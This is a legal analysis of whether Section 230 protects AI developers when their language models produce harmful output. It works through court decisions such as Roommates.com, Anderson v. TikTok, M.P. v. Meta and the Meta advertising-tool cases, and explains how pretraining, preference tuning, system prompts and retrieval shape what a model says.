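# When shaping a model through training counts as materially contributing to its outputs

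## Section 230 and the four ways a developer shapes a model

Section 230, a United States statute passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided. It applies most easily when a user writes a post and a company displays it. A language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, composes a new reply to each question using patterns learned from a very large body of other people's writing. Whether the model's developer, the company that trained it, can rely on the statute depends on who counts as the provider of that reply.

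Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google over replies of this kind. According to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, he alleges that Google's AI products falsely gave him a criminal conviction for assault, among other things, and cited fabricated sources. If a stranger had posted that accusation on a website, the stranger would be its provider and the website could rely on Section 230. If a newspaper's own reporter had written it, the newspaper could be held liable for it. With a chatbot, there are at least three possible providers: the user who typed the question, the people whose writing went into the training data, and the developer, which chose the data and trained the model on it. A court applying Section 230 to such a claim has to decide who provided the accusation, and there can be more than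 one provider.

### The words of the statute

The central rule is Section 230(c)(1). Under the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, a court may not treat a company that runs an "interactive computer service", or anyone who uses one, as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". Under Section 230(f)(3), an information content provider is any person or entity that bears responsibility, "in whole or in part", for the "creation or development" of information available through the internet or a similar service.

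Two phrases in that definition are important for AI. "In whole or in part" means that one statement can have several providers, so a company can be one even if a user or an outside author also contributed. Listing "development" alongside "creation" suggests that a party can be responsible for information it did not write. Congress did not define "development". On the broadest reading, a website would develop every post it formatted or promoted, which would leave little protection. Courts have narrowed the term with the material-contribution test, which depends on whether the service contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and the neutral-tools test, which depends on whether it only offered tools that users could use for lawful or unlawful purposes.

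A company can be a service and a content provider at once. What counts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), an overview by the research staff of the US Congress, is whether the company developed the particular content behind the claim. In a shorter guide with the same title, *Section 230* (2024), the Congressional Research Service divides the defence into three elements:

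1. The defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker.
3. The claim rests on information that another information content provider supplied.

A chatbot that people reach over the internet should easily meet the first element. The statutory definition covers services that give multiple users access to a computer server, and courts have applied it to Google, Facebook and Amazon, and even to libraries and employers. It also covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes a chatbot that summarises web pages. But that wording only helps to show that the developer runs a covered service, not whether the developer also helped to create the summary.

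Whether the second element is met depends on the claim. Defamation claims readily meet it, because the wrong is publishing a false statement. Claims that a company designed a product badly have had mixed results, and claimants have done better with some claims that a company failed to warn of a danger. Under the approach that the Ninth Circuit restated in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a court looks at the legal duty behind each claim, and Section 230 bars the claim if the company could meet that duty only by monitoring what third parties post. The third element is the hardest to apply to a language model, because the developer has to identify someone else who provided the words.

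Under Section 230(e), a defendant cannot use Section 230 against a federal criminal prosecution, claims under intellectual property law or the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (which governs wiretapping), or certain sex trafficking claims. States may enforce their own laws so far as these are consistent with the section. The intellectual property exception has a large effect on AI litigation because a songwriter or publisher who sues for copyright infringement does not have to overcome Section 230. A ruling on copied text can therefore show how a court assigns responsibility for an output without being a ruling on the statute. Section 230(c)(2) separately protects good-faith decisions to restrict objectionable material.

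### Losing the defence and losing the case

If a developer cannot use Section 230, the claimant must still prove a wrong, as with any other defendant. Defamation generally requires a false statement of fact about the claimant, communicated to someone else with the necessary degree of fault, and either harm or a rule that presumes it. Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and damage caused by the breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the same point about copyright claims, where an exception removes Section 230 immunity but the claimant must still show infringement.

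The two issues are separate. Section 230 can defeat a claim over unlawful speech, because its protection does not depend on the speech being lawful. A defendant can also win without Section 230. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable under an anti-terrorism statute, whether or not Section 230 protected it.

Much of the early litigation over chatbots has bypassed the statute in this way. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm publication, found that courts were deciding these disputes under ordinary defamation, negligence and product law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), for example, a federal court in Florida let claims go forward over a child's allegedly harmful conversations with a chatbot. The court found it plausible that the defendants owed a duty of care because the risks of a humanlike system were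 foreseeable. A claimant who challenges a system's design may never have to argue about who provided a particular sentence, though a defendant can still reply that the claim is really about published content.

### *California v. Meta* and the cost of defending a case

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the western United States, decided what kind of protection Section 230 gives. The case arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Meta built Facebook and Instagram to encourage addictive use and failed to protect young people. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but let others proceed, and Meta appealed immediately.

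A party in federal court must ordinarily wait for a final judgment before it appeals. A narrow exception covers collateral orders. The order must conclusively settle an important question that is completely separate from the merits, and an appeal after judgment must come too late to protect the right at stake. Meta's argument depended mainly on the last condition. If Section 230 gives a company a right not to stand trial, winning an appeal after the trial cannot restore that right.

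The panel disagreed, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which an appeal court can still enforce after judgment, and not an immunity from suit. Meta had argued from the words "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" in Section 230(e)(3) that the part about liability would be redundant unless the part about a cause of action barred the lawsuit itself. The judges read the sentence as a rule that displaces inconsistent state law. They suggested that Congress might have repeated itself for safety, using "cause of action" to cover suits for injunctions and "liability" to cover orders from state agencies. They also pointed to other statutes in which Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

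Meta also failed to meet the other two conditions. The trial judge had left herself free to revisit Section 230, so her ruling was not conclusive. The issue was not separate from the merits either, because a court applying Section 230 must examine the content and context of the allegations behind each claim. The same would be true of a dispute over a model's output, where the developer's part in producing the words may bear on both the defence and the alleged wrong.

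A company that loses on Section 230 at the outset will therefore usually have to go through discovery, in which each side hands over internal documents, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief against Meta, emphasised discovery in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). For an AI developer, the documents could include records of how it selected training data, its guidelines for the people who rate answers, drafts of its system prompts and the results of its safety tests. A claimant would want these records in order to show a material contribution, and Quinn Emanuel expects the factual record of how companies design, train and deploy their systems to become decisive.

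The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the ruling misguided. It worries mainly that small services that cannot afford years of litigation may remove lawful speech to avoid it. It also cited *Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision by a larger panel of the same court, which described Section 230 as protection against "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The 2026 panel did not discuss that passage, but it said the court's earlier uses of "immunity from suit" were not binding because no previous case had considered whether a company could immediately appeal a denial. That is a reasonable answer on precedent, but it does not address the cost of litigation.

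After the ruling, a trial judge can still dismiss a claim early under Section 230, and a company that loses can ask the judge for permission to appeal, as Meta did unsuccessfully in an earlier round. The panel did not decide how far Section 230 reaches, as the journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc stressed in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026). EPIC reported that by 24 August Meta had asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

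### How a developer makes and runs a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given some text, the model uses the weights to calculate a probability for every word (strictly, every word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply, w₁ to wₙ, is therefore a product of many small predictions:

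P(w₁ … wₙ) = ∏ p(wₜ | c, w₁ … wₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and c for the context, all the text the model receives before it begins its reply. Pretraining and preference tuning change θ, which is the same for everyone who uses that version of the model. The system prompt, any retrieved documents and the user's prompt go into c.

| Step | How it works | Who supplies the words | Who makes the choice | What the choice affects |
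|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents | Mostly outside authors | Developer | Every reply |
| Preference tuning | Further training makes favoured kinds of answer more likely | Mostly the model itself; raters supply judgements | Developer | Every reply |
| System prompt | Standing instructions precede every conversation | Developer or deployer | Developer or deployer | Every reply in one product |
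| Retrieval | Software fetches documents when a question arrives | Authors of the documents | Developer or deployer designs the search; software picks the documents | The design affects every search; the documents affect one reply |
| User prompt | The user asks a question or gives an instruction | User | User | One conversation |

**Pretraining** records statistical regularities in a model's weights rather than storing documents as a database does. The model can still reproduce some passages word for word or nearly so (memorised text), but more often it recombines what it has learned. The result can be an invented claim, a false statement of fact that appears in no source. The difference between memorised text and invented claims bears directly on the word "another" in Section 230(c)(1), because a developer can name an outside author for an accusation the model repeats from a web page, while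 an accusation the model invents has no outside author.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from these mechanics. The Congressional Research Service cited one who argued in March 2023 that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input", and others who held that the program composes its own output, which makes the company behind it a creator. Cases about search engines give the first position some support. Two federal trial courts protected automatically suggested search terms, reasoning that the suggestions showed only that other websites and users had connected the claimant's name with those terms. The comparison is weak for an invented conviction, because a suggested term reflects a connection that other people made, whereas a full sentence can assert a crime that nobody had alleged.

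**Preference tuning** usually starts with several answers to the same question. Raters, who may be people or another AI model working from written principles, mark which answer is better, and training adjusts the weights to make answers of the preferred kind more probable. The developer chooses the raters or the rating model, writes the guidelines and decides how strongly the ratings should count. Few of these decisions concern a named person, but they can still change the odds of a false accusation. For example, if raters prefer confident biographies to answers that admit ignorance, the model will tend to invent details. The developer has then made such errors more likely without choosing any particular one. It is much harder to determine whether this makes the developer responsible "in part" for a particular sentence than whether the developer wrote it.

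A **system prompt** is closer to ordinary authorship. Someone at the developer, or at the deployer that built a product on the model, wrote the instructions and can change them in minutes without retraining the model. The instructions may set a tone, forbid a subject or require the model to cite a source before it mentions a criminal record. Users often never see them. If the developer and the deployer are different companies, responsibility for the weights and for the instructions can fall on different defendants.

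**Retrieval** makes a chatbot more like a search engine, because the software selects documents that other people wrote, but the model still writes the answer. The Congressional Research Service describes a suit in which a man alleged that an AI summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. On his account, the defamatory part was the connection between the facts, even if each one was accurate and came from an outside source. The Congressional Research Service also quotes a group of scholars who place AI products on a spectrum from a retrieval search engine, which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to a "creative engine", which it is less likely to cover.

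The **user prompt** comes last, and its contribution varies widely. A user who asks about Robby Starbuck's identity supplies only a name. If the user instead requests a news story saying he was convicted of assault, the user has supplied the accusation, and the developer has a much stronger argument that another person provided the unlawful part.

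## Roommates.com and the origin of the two tests

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit worked out how to divide responsibility between a website and its users. Eleven judges heard the case en banc, rather than the usual three. Roommates.com matched people renting out rooms with people looking for them. Two California fair housing groups sued, alleging that the site helped its subscribers discriminate. The federal Fair Housing Act forbids notices about renting a dwelling that indicate a preference based on characteristics including race, religion, sex and family status. A similar California statute also covers sexual orientation. Roommates.com argued that Section 230 protected it because its subscribers had provided the preferences.

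Eight of the eleven judges accepted that argument for one part of the site and rejected it for the rest.

### The questions, the filters and the comment box

Subscribers had to complete a profile before they could use the site. The form asked for their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live in the home, then asked for their preferences in a roommate on the same points. Subscribers chose their answers from menus the site had written. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority, separated asking the questions from displaying the answers. Asking was entirely the site's own conduct. An estate agent may not ask a buyer's race face to face, and the majority saw no reason why a similar question should become lawful online.

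Displaying the answers was a harder issue because subscribers had chosen them. The majority still held that the site had helped to develop the answers, because it had required people to answer in order to join and had limited what they could answer.

The site then used the answers to decide which listings each subscriber could find in a search and which new listings it emailed to them. A gay man, for example, would not receive an email about a room whose owner had asked for straight tenants only. The majority reasoned that if the site had no protection for demanding the answers, it also had none for using them to steer people away from housing. It contrasted the site with a general search engine, which does not build unlawful criteria into its searches.

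The form also had an open box headed "Additional Comments", where the site encouraged subscribers to write a paragraph or two about themselves and the roommate they wanted. Some demanded a roommate of a particular race or religion. The majority held that the site was immune from liability for these comments, because subscribers decided what to write and the site published it as written. The housing groups argued that someone who had just answered questions about sex and children would read the box as an invitation to state more preferences of the same kind. The majority thought any such encouragement was extremely weak.

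So the site lost protection for fairly mild preferences that subscribers picked from a menu but kept it for openly racist ones they typed into a box. The difference was that the site had required subscribers to state a preference about sex or children, while those who demanded a white roommate had come up with that themselves.

To explain these results, the majority gave "development" a narrow meaning. A site develops content by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", not by adding to it generally. That phrase gave the material-contribution test its name, and the neutral-tools test comes from the same opinion. The majority's example of a neutral tool was an ordinary search engine. A person who types "white roommate" into it may be looking for something unlawful, but the engine contributes nothing to the unlawfulness.

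The majority's other examples show that both tests depend closely on the law behind the claim. A dating site may require users to state their sex, race and religion through menus, and let them search by those categories, because people may lawfully choose a date on those grounds. Nearly identical software can therefore be neutral on a dating site but not on a housing site. Similarly, a site that corrects a user's spelling or trims a message for length keeps its protection, provided the edit has nothing to do with what makes the message unlawful. But if an editor deletes "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a piece of art, the site loses protection for that message, because the edit turned an innocent message into a libel.

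The majority added that courts should decide close cases in favour of the website. Otherwise, it said, sites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from claims that they had encouraged, or tacitly accepted, someone else's illegal conduct.

### The site wins on the merits

The 2008 ruling did not decide whether the site had broken housing law. The trial judge then found that it had, ordered it to stop, and awarded the housing groups $494,714.40 in legal fees. The site appealed again, and in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC*, Kozinski (2012) held for a three-judge panel that neither the federal nor the California housing statute applies to choosing a roommate.

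The decision depended on the word "dwelling", which the federal Act defines as a building or part of one that a family occupies as a residence. The panel read this as an independent living unit, so the Act did not apply to people sharing one. It doubted that Congress in the 1960s had meant to make women accept men as roommates. It also thought that applying the Act to roommates could violate the right of intimate association, which protects close personal relationships. Few relationships are closer than that between roommates, who share a kitchen and a bathroom. When a statute has two reasonable readings and one raises a serious constitutional problem, courts adopt the other. The panel did so, and read the California statute the same way. Kozinski wrote that the site would quite clearly have violated the federal Act if the Act covered shared homes.

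The site had therefore lost its Section 230 defence over conduct that was lawful all along. This partly supports Judge M. Margaret McKeown's objection, in her 2008 dissent, that the majority was deciding immunity by assuming an illegality that no court had yet found. But courts usually consider Section 230 at the start of a case, when they have only the allegations, and if they had to wait for proof of illegality, they could not end weak cases early. The drawback of the material-contribution test is that a defendant can be denied immunity, litigate for years (this suit dated from 2003), and then turn out not to have contributed materially to anything unlawful.

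### How much encouragement is too much

The Ninth Circuit had already considered menus in *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003). An impostor created a dating profile in the name of the actress Christianne Carafano, partly by choosing from the site's prepared answers, one of which indicated that she was looking for a one-night stand. The court held that the site was immune. In 2008 the *Roommates.com* majority agreed with that result but disavowed any suggestion that a site is automatically immune whenever content originates with someone else. It reasoned that a dating site does nothing wrong by offering that answer, and that the profile was unlawful because it falsely attributed the answer to Carafano, which only the impostor had done.

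The Tenth Circuit went further against a defendant in *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009). Accusearch ran a website that sold personal information, including records of private telephone calls, which federal law requires phone companies to keep confidential. Customers placed orders, and Accusearch paid outside researchers to fill them. The court held that a service is responsible for developing offensive content if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". The records were offensive because they were confidential and somebody had exposed them. Accusearch had requested and paid for that exposure, so it was not a neutral conduit for its researchers.

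In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), the Sixth Circuit refused to base a test on the word "encourages", which is imprecise. Dirty World ran a gossip site that invited visitors to submit "dirt". Anonymous visitors accused Sarah Jones, a teacher and professional cheerleader, of sleeping with football players and having sexually transmitted infections. The site's manager, Nik Richie, selected a small share of each day's submissions for publication and added his own remarks, including a crude one about teachers. A jury awarded Jones $338,000, but the Sixth Circuit reversed the judgment.

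The court gave two main reasons. First, if encouragement were enough, nearly every site that invites strong opinions would count as a developer of the libels it received. Second, Richie commented after the accusations were posted, so even if he had adopted them, he could not have contributed to what made them defamatory. A site owner remains responsible for his own words, but Jones was suing over the visitors' words. The court defined material contribution as being responsible for what makes the displayed content unlawful, as opposed to doing something merely necessary to display it.

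*Accusearch* and *Dirty World* are compatible, though there is some tension between them. An invitation to send gossip is not a request for libel, because gossip can be true or mere opinion, whereas a request for someone's private phone records can hardly be filled lawfully. The difficult cases are those in which a service asks for material that is often, but not always, unlawful.

In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a locksmith named Douglas Kimzey tried to avoid Section 230 after a customer gave his business a bad review. He argued that the one-star rating beside the review was Yelp's own statement because Yelp had designed the star system. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument and called the system a neutral tool, since users supply the ratings and Yelp's software combines them into a single figure. The court added that circulating a review more widely, for instance through Google, does not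 amount to creating it. The neutral-tool reasoning works well for an average, which anyone can trace back to the users' ratings. It would work less well for software whose output includes a claim that no user supplied.

*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) extended the idea of a neutral tool to recommendations. Wesley Greer asked on a social site called Experience Project where he could buy heroin. The site's software suggested groups to users and emailed them when others replied. Greer made contact with a dealer through the site, bought heroin that contained fentanyl, and died. His mother argued that the recommendations and notifications were the site's own conduct. The Ninth Circuit held that such features "are not content in and of themselves", because they help users communicate. The software worked the same way for every subject, and Greer and the dealer had supplied everything unlawful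 in the exchange.

### The dispute over algorithms

The Third Circuit took a different view of recommendations five years later. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people record themselves choking until they pass out. Her mother alleged that TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on her For You Page, the feed that TikTok compiles for each user. Judge Shwartz (2024) held for the majority in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* that Section 230 did not bar the claims over that recommendation.

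The Third Circuit started from the statute's protection for information "provided by another". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute about state laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court had said that a platform engages in its own expressive activity, protected by the First Amendment, when it compiles other people's posts according to its own editorial judgement. The Third Circuit concluded that if curation is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it must also be so under Section 230. Other users had provided the video, but the mother was suing over TikTok's recommendation of it.

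The majority limited its ruling in ways that later accounts sometimes omit. TikTok had conceded that its algorithm was indistinguishable from the ones in *Moody*, so the court did not decide whether every algorithm is expressive. The conclusion also depended on TikTok having promoted the video without any specific request. The majority said that if Nylah had searched for the challenge, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's videos. A chatbot's developer could cite that remark, because a chatbot answers only when asked. No court in this group of cases considered the point, and the comparison is imperfect because a search returns existing videos, while a chatbot composes something new.

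The weak step in the ruling is its move from the First Amendment to Section 230. A newspaper editor who selects readers' letters exercises protected judgement, but the readers still wrote them. Courts had long read Section 230 as protecting such editorial decisions, and Shwartz acknowledged that the ruling might depart from the views of seven other circuits and conflict with an earlier Third Circuit case. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, thought the court had reached the right outcome through doubtful reasoning. The law professor Eric Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, rejected the outcome as well, arguing that there is no justice in a case where "the wrong entities are held liable". Judge Paul Matey, who wrote separately in *Anderson*, did not rely on *Moody*. He would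 have protected TikTok for hosting the videos but not for distributing and recommending videos it knew could be harmful.

Five months later the Fourth Circuit ruled the other way. Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. The daughter of one victim, known in the case as M.P., alleged that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product that had radicalised Roof, because it was designed to favour divisive content that keeps people on the site. Judge Keenan (2025), in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc*, held for the majority that Section 230 barred her state-law claims. M.P. could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one sort of content over another, and arranging content is what publishers do. A newspaper that puts the story most likely to sell copies on its front page is still acting as a publisher, and so is a website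 that uses an algorithm to make that kind of choice.

The ruling is narrower for AI than it appears. The parties did not seriously dispute that other people had provided the racist posts, so the court decided only whether the claims treated Facebook as a publisher and did not need to ask whether Facebook had contributed materially to the posts. To show that automation makes no difference, it cited cases including *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* and *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google*, both about Google's handling of other people's information. It also quoted, via a Second Circuit case, a sentence from *Carafano* that gives a site full immunity so long as a third party willingly provides the essential content. That sentence is in tension with what the Ninth Circuit said about *Carafano* in 2008.

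Judge Allison Rushing agreed with the majority about the news feed but not about "Groups You Should Join", a feature in which Facebook wrote the words and addressed them to the user. She accepted that the feature draws on users' behaviour, which is third-party conduct, but regarded the resulting message as Facebook's own. The majority replied that M.P. had never alleged that Roof saw such a message, and left the issue open. Rushing's distinction between a system's inputs and its outputs is the part of *M.P.* most relevant to language models, although she was writing about a recommendation and in partial dissent.

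A New York appeals court faced almost the same facts after the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, where a teenager who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people at a grocery store. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit, Discord and several other companies. The court voted three to two to dismiss the claims. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, Justice Lindley (2025) followed *M.P.* and rejected *Anderson*. The majority reasoned that if recommending a post made it the platform's own speech, every platform with an algorithm would be liable for every libel it recommended. It added that Congress had passed Section 230 to reverse a 1995 decision that held a service liable as a publisher because it screened its message boards, and that *Anderson* would bring back a similar result.

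The *Patterson* majority added that the companies would win even under *Anderson*. If the recommendations were the companies' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them, a defence TikTok had not raised in that case. The court described this as a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition. The argument was easier to make because the claimants had conceded that the racist posts were constitutionally protected. It would be much less help to a company that had itself made a defamatory statement.

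The two dissenters in *Patterson* thought the claimants were attacking features that make a product addictive whatever it displays, such as notifications sent through the night. In their view, those claims did not depend on third-party content. They also argued that if Section 230 did apply, using an algorithm to push different content to each user amounts to "development". That argument goes well beyond the material-contribution test, since the posts would have been just as racist without the algorithm.

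Neither case has produced a final answer. The Supreme Court declined to hear M.P.'s appeal on 6 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025). The refusal set no precedent and left the Third and Fourth Circuits in conflict. *Patterson* went to New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which listed Section 230 among the issues for argument in September 2026. The court upheld the dismissals in November by four votes to three, according to Peltz's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026). It held that the shooting was not a natural and foreseeable consequence of how Meta, Google and Reddit had designed their platforms. That ruling concerns causation, as did the Fourth Circuit's second ground in *M.P.*, and does not depend on who provided the content. The court upheld the dismissals for the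 remaining companies for different reasons. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) described questions of corporate liability and free expression as unresolved.

### The questions a court asks

No court has adopted a single checklist, but the decisions on who provided the content come down to four questions.

1. What exactly is unlawful in the content? In *Carafano* it was the false attribution and in *Accusearch* the exposure of confidential records. Much of the dispute over algorithms is really about this question. If the unlawful thing is the video, TikTok did not provide it. If it is the act of recommending the video to a child, TikTok did.
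2. Who supplied that element? A service can select, format, rate or circulate a statement without supplying what makes it unlawful. Deleting the word "not" can be enough to supply it.
3. Did the service build the tool to elicit that element? The Roommates.com menus asked for preferences that housing law allegedly forbade. The comment box asked for a paragraph about anything.
4. Did the user have a free choice? Subscribers to Roommates.com had to answer, and had to use the site's answers. Visitors to Dirty World could have written something true, or nothing.

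The first two questions belong mainly to the material-contribution test and the last two to the neutral-tools test. The Ninth Circuit treated the tests as two sides of one idea in 2008, and they usually agree. They can give different answers when a tool is designed to treat all content alike but supplies the unlawful element itself. Suppose a site uses software to shorten every customer review, and the software turns "the chef did not poison anyone" into "the chef did poison anyone". The tool has a lawful purpose and treats all reviews alike, so it looks neutral. But the customer wrote something harmless, and the accusation came from the software. The 2008 opinion does not settle this example, because the editor in its own hypothetical removes "not" in order to create a libel, and the opinion protects trimming only when the edits are unrelated to the illegality. A developer whose model invents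 a crime would argue that the tool is neutral, and the person accused would argue that no one else could have supplied the accusation.

The tests can also differ in the opposite direction. A site that solicits damaging gossip about named people is hardly neutral about what it receives, and a court that looked only at the tool's design might well deny it protection. Under the material-contribution test as applied in *Dirty World*, the site keeps its protection because its visitors supplied the falsehoods. Under the *Accusearch* formula, the result would depend on how specific the invitation was.

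When the tests conflict, courts have better reason to apply the material-contribution test, because it is based on the statute's definition of an information content provider as someone responsible "in whole or in part" for "creation or development". The word "neutral" does not appear in that definition or in Section 230(c)(1), and Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned the neutral-tools test at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. A tool's neutrality is still useful evidence that the unlawful part came from the user, but it is much weaker evidence when the user asked an innocent question and the unlawful part appeared only in the reply.

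## Meta's tools for writing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, supplies advertisers with software that chooses who sees an advertisement, rearranges its parts and, more recently, writes some of its text. Several people who say this software harmed them have sued in California. The judges had to decide how much a company can do to a customer's advertisement before the company becomes one of its providers. They ruled on Section 230 at the pleading stage, when a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the claim could succeed. The rulings therefore show what a claimant has to allege but don't establish what Meta's software did.

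### Choosing the audience

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user, wanted life insurance and alleged that Facebook had kept insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. One of the advertisements went only to men aged 30 to 49. She sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a California statute that forbids businesses from discriminating against customers. In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023; the opinion is misdated 2022), the California Court of Appeal let her claims proceed and held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook.

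Liapes alleged that age and gender affected the audience at three stages. First, advertisers had to select an age range and a gender. The default setting covered all adults, but Facebook urged advertisers in its training material to narrow it. Second, an advertiser could supply a list of typical customers, and Facebook's software would use age and gender, among other things, to find similar people. Third, if an advertiser selected an audience of 500,000 but paid for only 50,000 showings, a delivery algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. According to Liapes, the algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when the advertiser had not requested this.

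The trial judge had called these tools neutral. The appeal court disagreed. It found little difference between them and the menus in *Roommates.com*, and contrasted them with the blank text boxes in *Dyroff*. It said, quoting *Kimzey*, that a neutral system must do "absolutely nothing to enhance" the unlawful message beyond the user's own words.

The comparison with *Roommates.com* works best for the delivery algorithm, because the advertiser had expressed no preference and any discrimination was Facebook's own. It works less well for the audience menu, because the 2008 majority said that a housing site keeps its protection if it does not require users to apply discriminatory criteria, and Facebook's advertisers could keep the default setting.

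Treating Facebook as a developer of content is also a problem because nothing in the insurance advertisements was unlawful, and Liapes's complaint was that she had not seen them. Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, asked what it means to "actively shape an audience" and why doing so should remove a publisher's protection. The court could have reasoned more simply that Liapes was suing over Facebook's own discrimination, though a judge who followed *M.P. v. Meta* might reply that choosing an audience is part of publishing.

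### Altering an advertisement's appearance

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, learned in 2019 that Facebook advertisements were using his name and face to promote bogus cryptocurrency investments. He complained to the company several times and sued in 2021. A state judge dismissed the case the following year, mainly under Section 230. Forrest amended his complaint, Meta moved the case to federal court, and in June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts let much of it proceed.

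Forrest's amended complaint alleged that scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's software determined what the finished advertisements looked like. The software could mix and match images, video, text and sound, and use generative AI to produce versions that people were more likely to respond to. Pitts acknowledged that Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools worked or what they had contributed to the advertisements at issue. But Section 230 is a defence, so Meta could win on the pleadings only if the allegations left no dispute that scammers alone had provided the unlawful content. It was enough for Forrest that the tools "could at least potentially contribute" to the illegality.

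*Forrest v. Meta* is therefore mainly a ruling about who has to prove what, and when. In *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, Goldman thought the judge had rewarded vague pleading. He pointed to *Goddard v. Google*, an older case in which Google kept its protection even though it had allegedly made suggestions to fraudulent advertisers. He also complained that the *Roommates.com* opinion used the phrase "neutral tools" five times without defining it.

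Proof will be difficult for Forrest because a change to an advertisement's appearance need not affect what makes it unlawful. If a picture falsely shows him endorsing a cryptocurrency, a brighter background does not make the endorsement more false. Mixing and matching an advertiser's materials could matter more. If an advertiser uploads a photograph of a banker for one purpose and a promise of huge returns for another, and the software combines them, it creates a false endorsement that the advertiser may never have composed.

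Forrest needed Meta's records to show what happened to a particular advertisement, but Meta had not kept them all. On 10 August 2026 Pitts found the company grossly negligent in failing to preserve data about its optimisation tools. He said that any reasonable social media company would have known such tools were central to a Section 230 defence. If an advertisement's delivery records are incomplete, the court will now assume that every optimisation the software created for it appeared in a version that people saw. Jurors may also infer that the lost data was unfavourable to Meta, but only if they find that Meta meant to deprive Forrest of it. AFP reported that the judge had not found an intent to cause harm, and that he was expected to hear Meta's immunity argument by the end of the year.

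Under the order, Forrest does not have to prove that the software altered some of the advertisements. He must still show that the alterations contributed to what made the advertisements unlawful. Other companies whose software rewrites customers' material have been warned that they may need to keep both the original and the rewritten version.

### Writing new text

Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, of the same federal district as Pitts, decided two cases about similar frauds on 24 March 2026. In a pump-and-dump scheme, fraudsters promote a cheap share and sell their own holdings once the price rises, leaving later buyers with the loss. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors had clicked on advertisements for share-tipping groups and joined WhatsApp chats, where scammers persuaded them to buy shares in a Chinese company, China Liberal Education Holdings. The shares became nearly worthless. Some of the advertisements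 appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America, offering free trading tips.

The investors said the scammers had used three of Meta's tools. One selected the format likely to perform best, and another combined an advertiser's images and text in new ways for different viewers. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to alter images and write variations of the text. The investors counted at least 86 variations of the advertisements featuring Subramanian.

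Seeborg held that Section 230 did not bar the claims at that stage. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy published the longest extracts from his opinion in *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). He treated the false statements that had induced people to click as the source of the illegality, then asked whether Meta had produced any of them. He relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had requested an advertisement from Advantage+ Creative asking whether people were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool used that wording but added an invitation to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system", which the journalist had not written. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without inspiration from scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

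The experiment is good evidence of what the tool could do but weaker evidence of what it did in this fraud, because nobody had yet shown which words in the Subramanian advertisements came from the scammers and which came from Meta. At the pleading stage, the investors needed only a plausible allegation, and the experiment helped them make one. At trial, they would have needed records of how the advertisements were drafted, similar to the records missing in *Forrest*.

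Seeborg's treatment of the other two tools is less convincing, because making an advertisement look more attractive does not make its promises false. He read *Forrest* as accepting that a company can lose protection by optimising an advertisement's appearance to attract attention, and described the investors' case as stronger because it also involved generated text and images. The generated sentences are a much better basis for the ruling.

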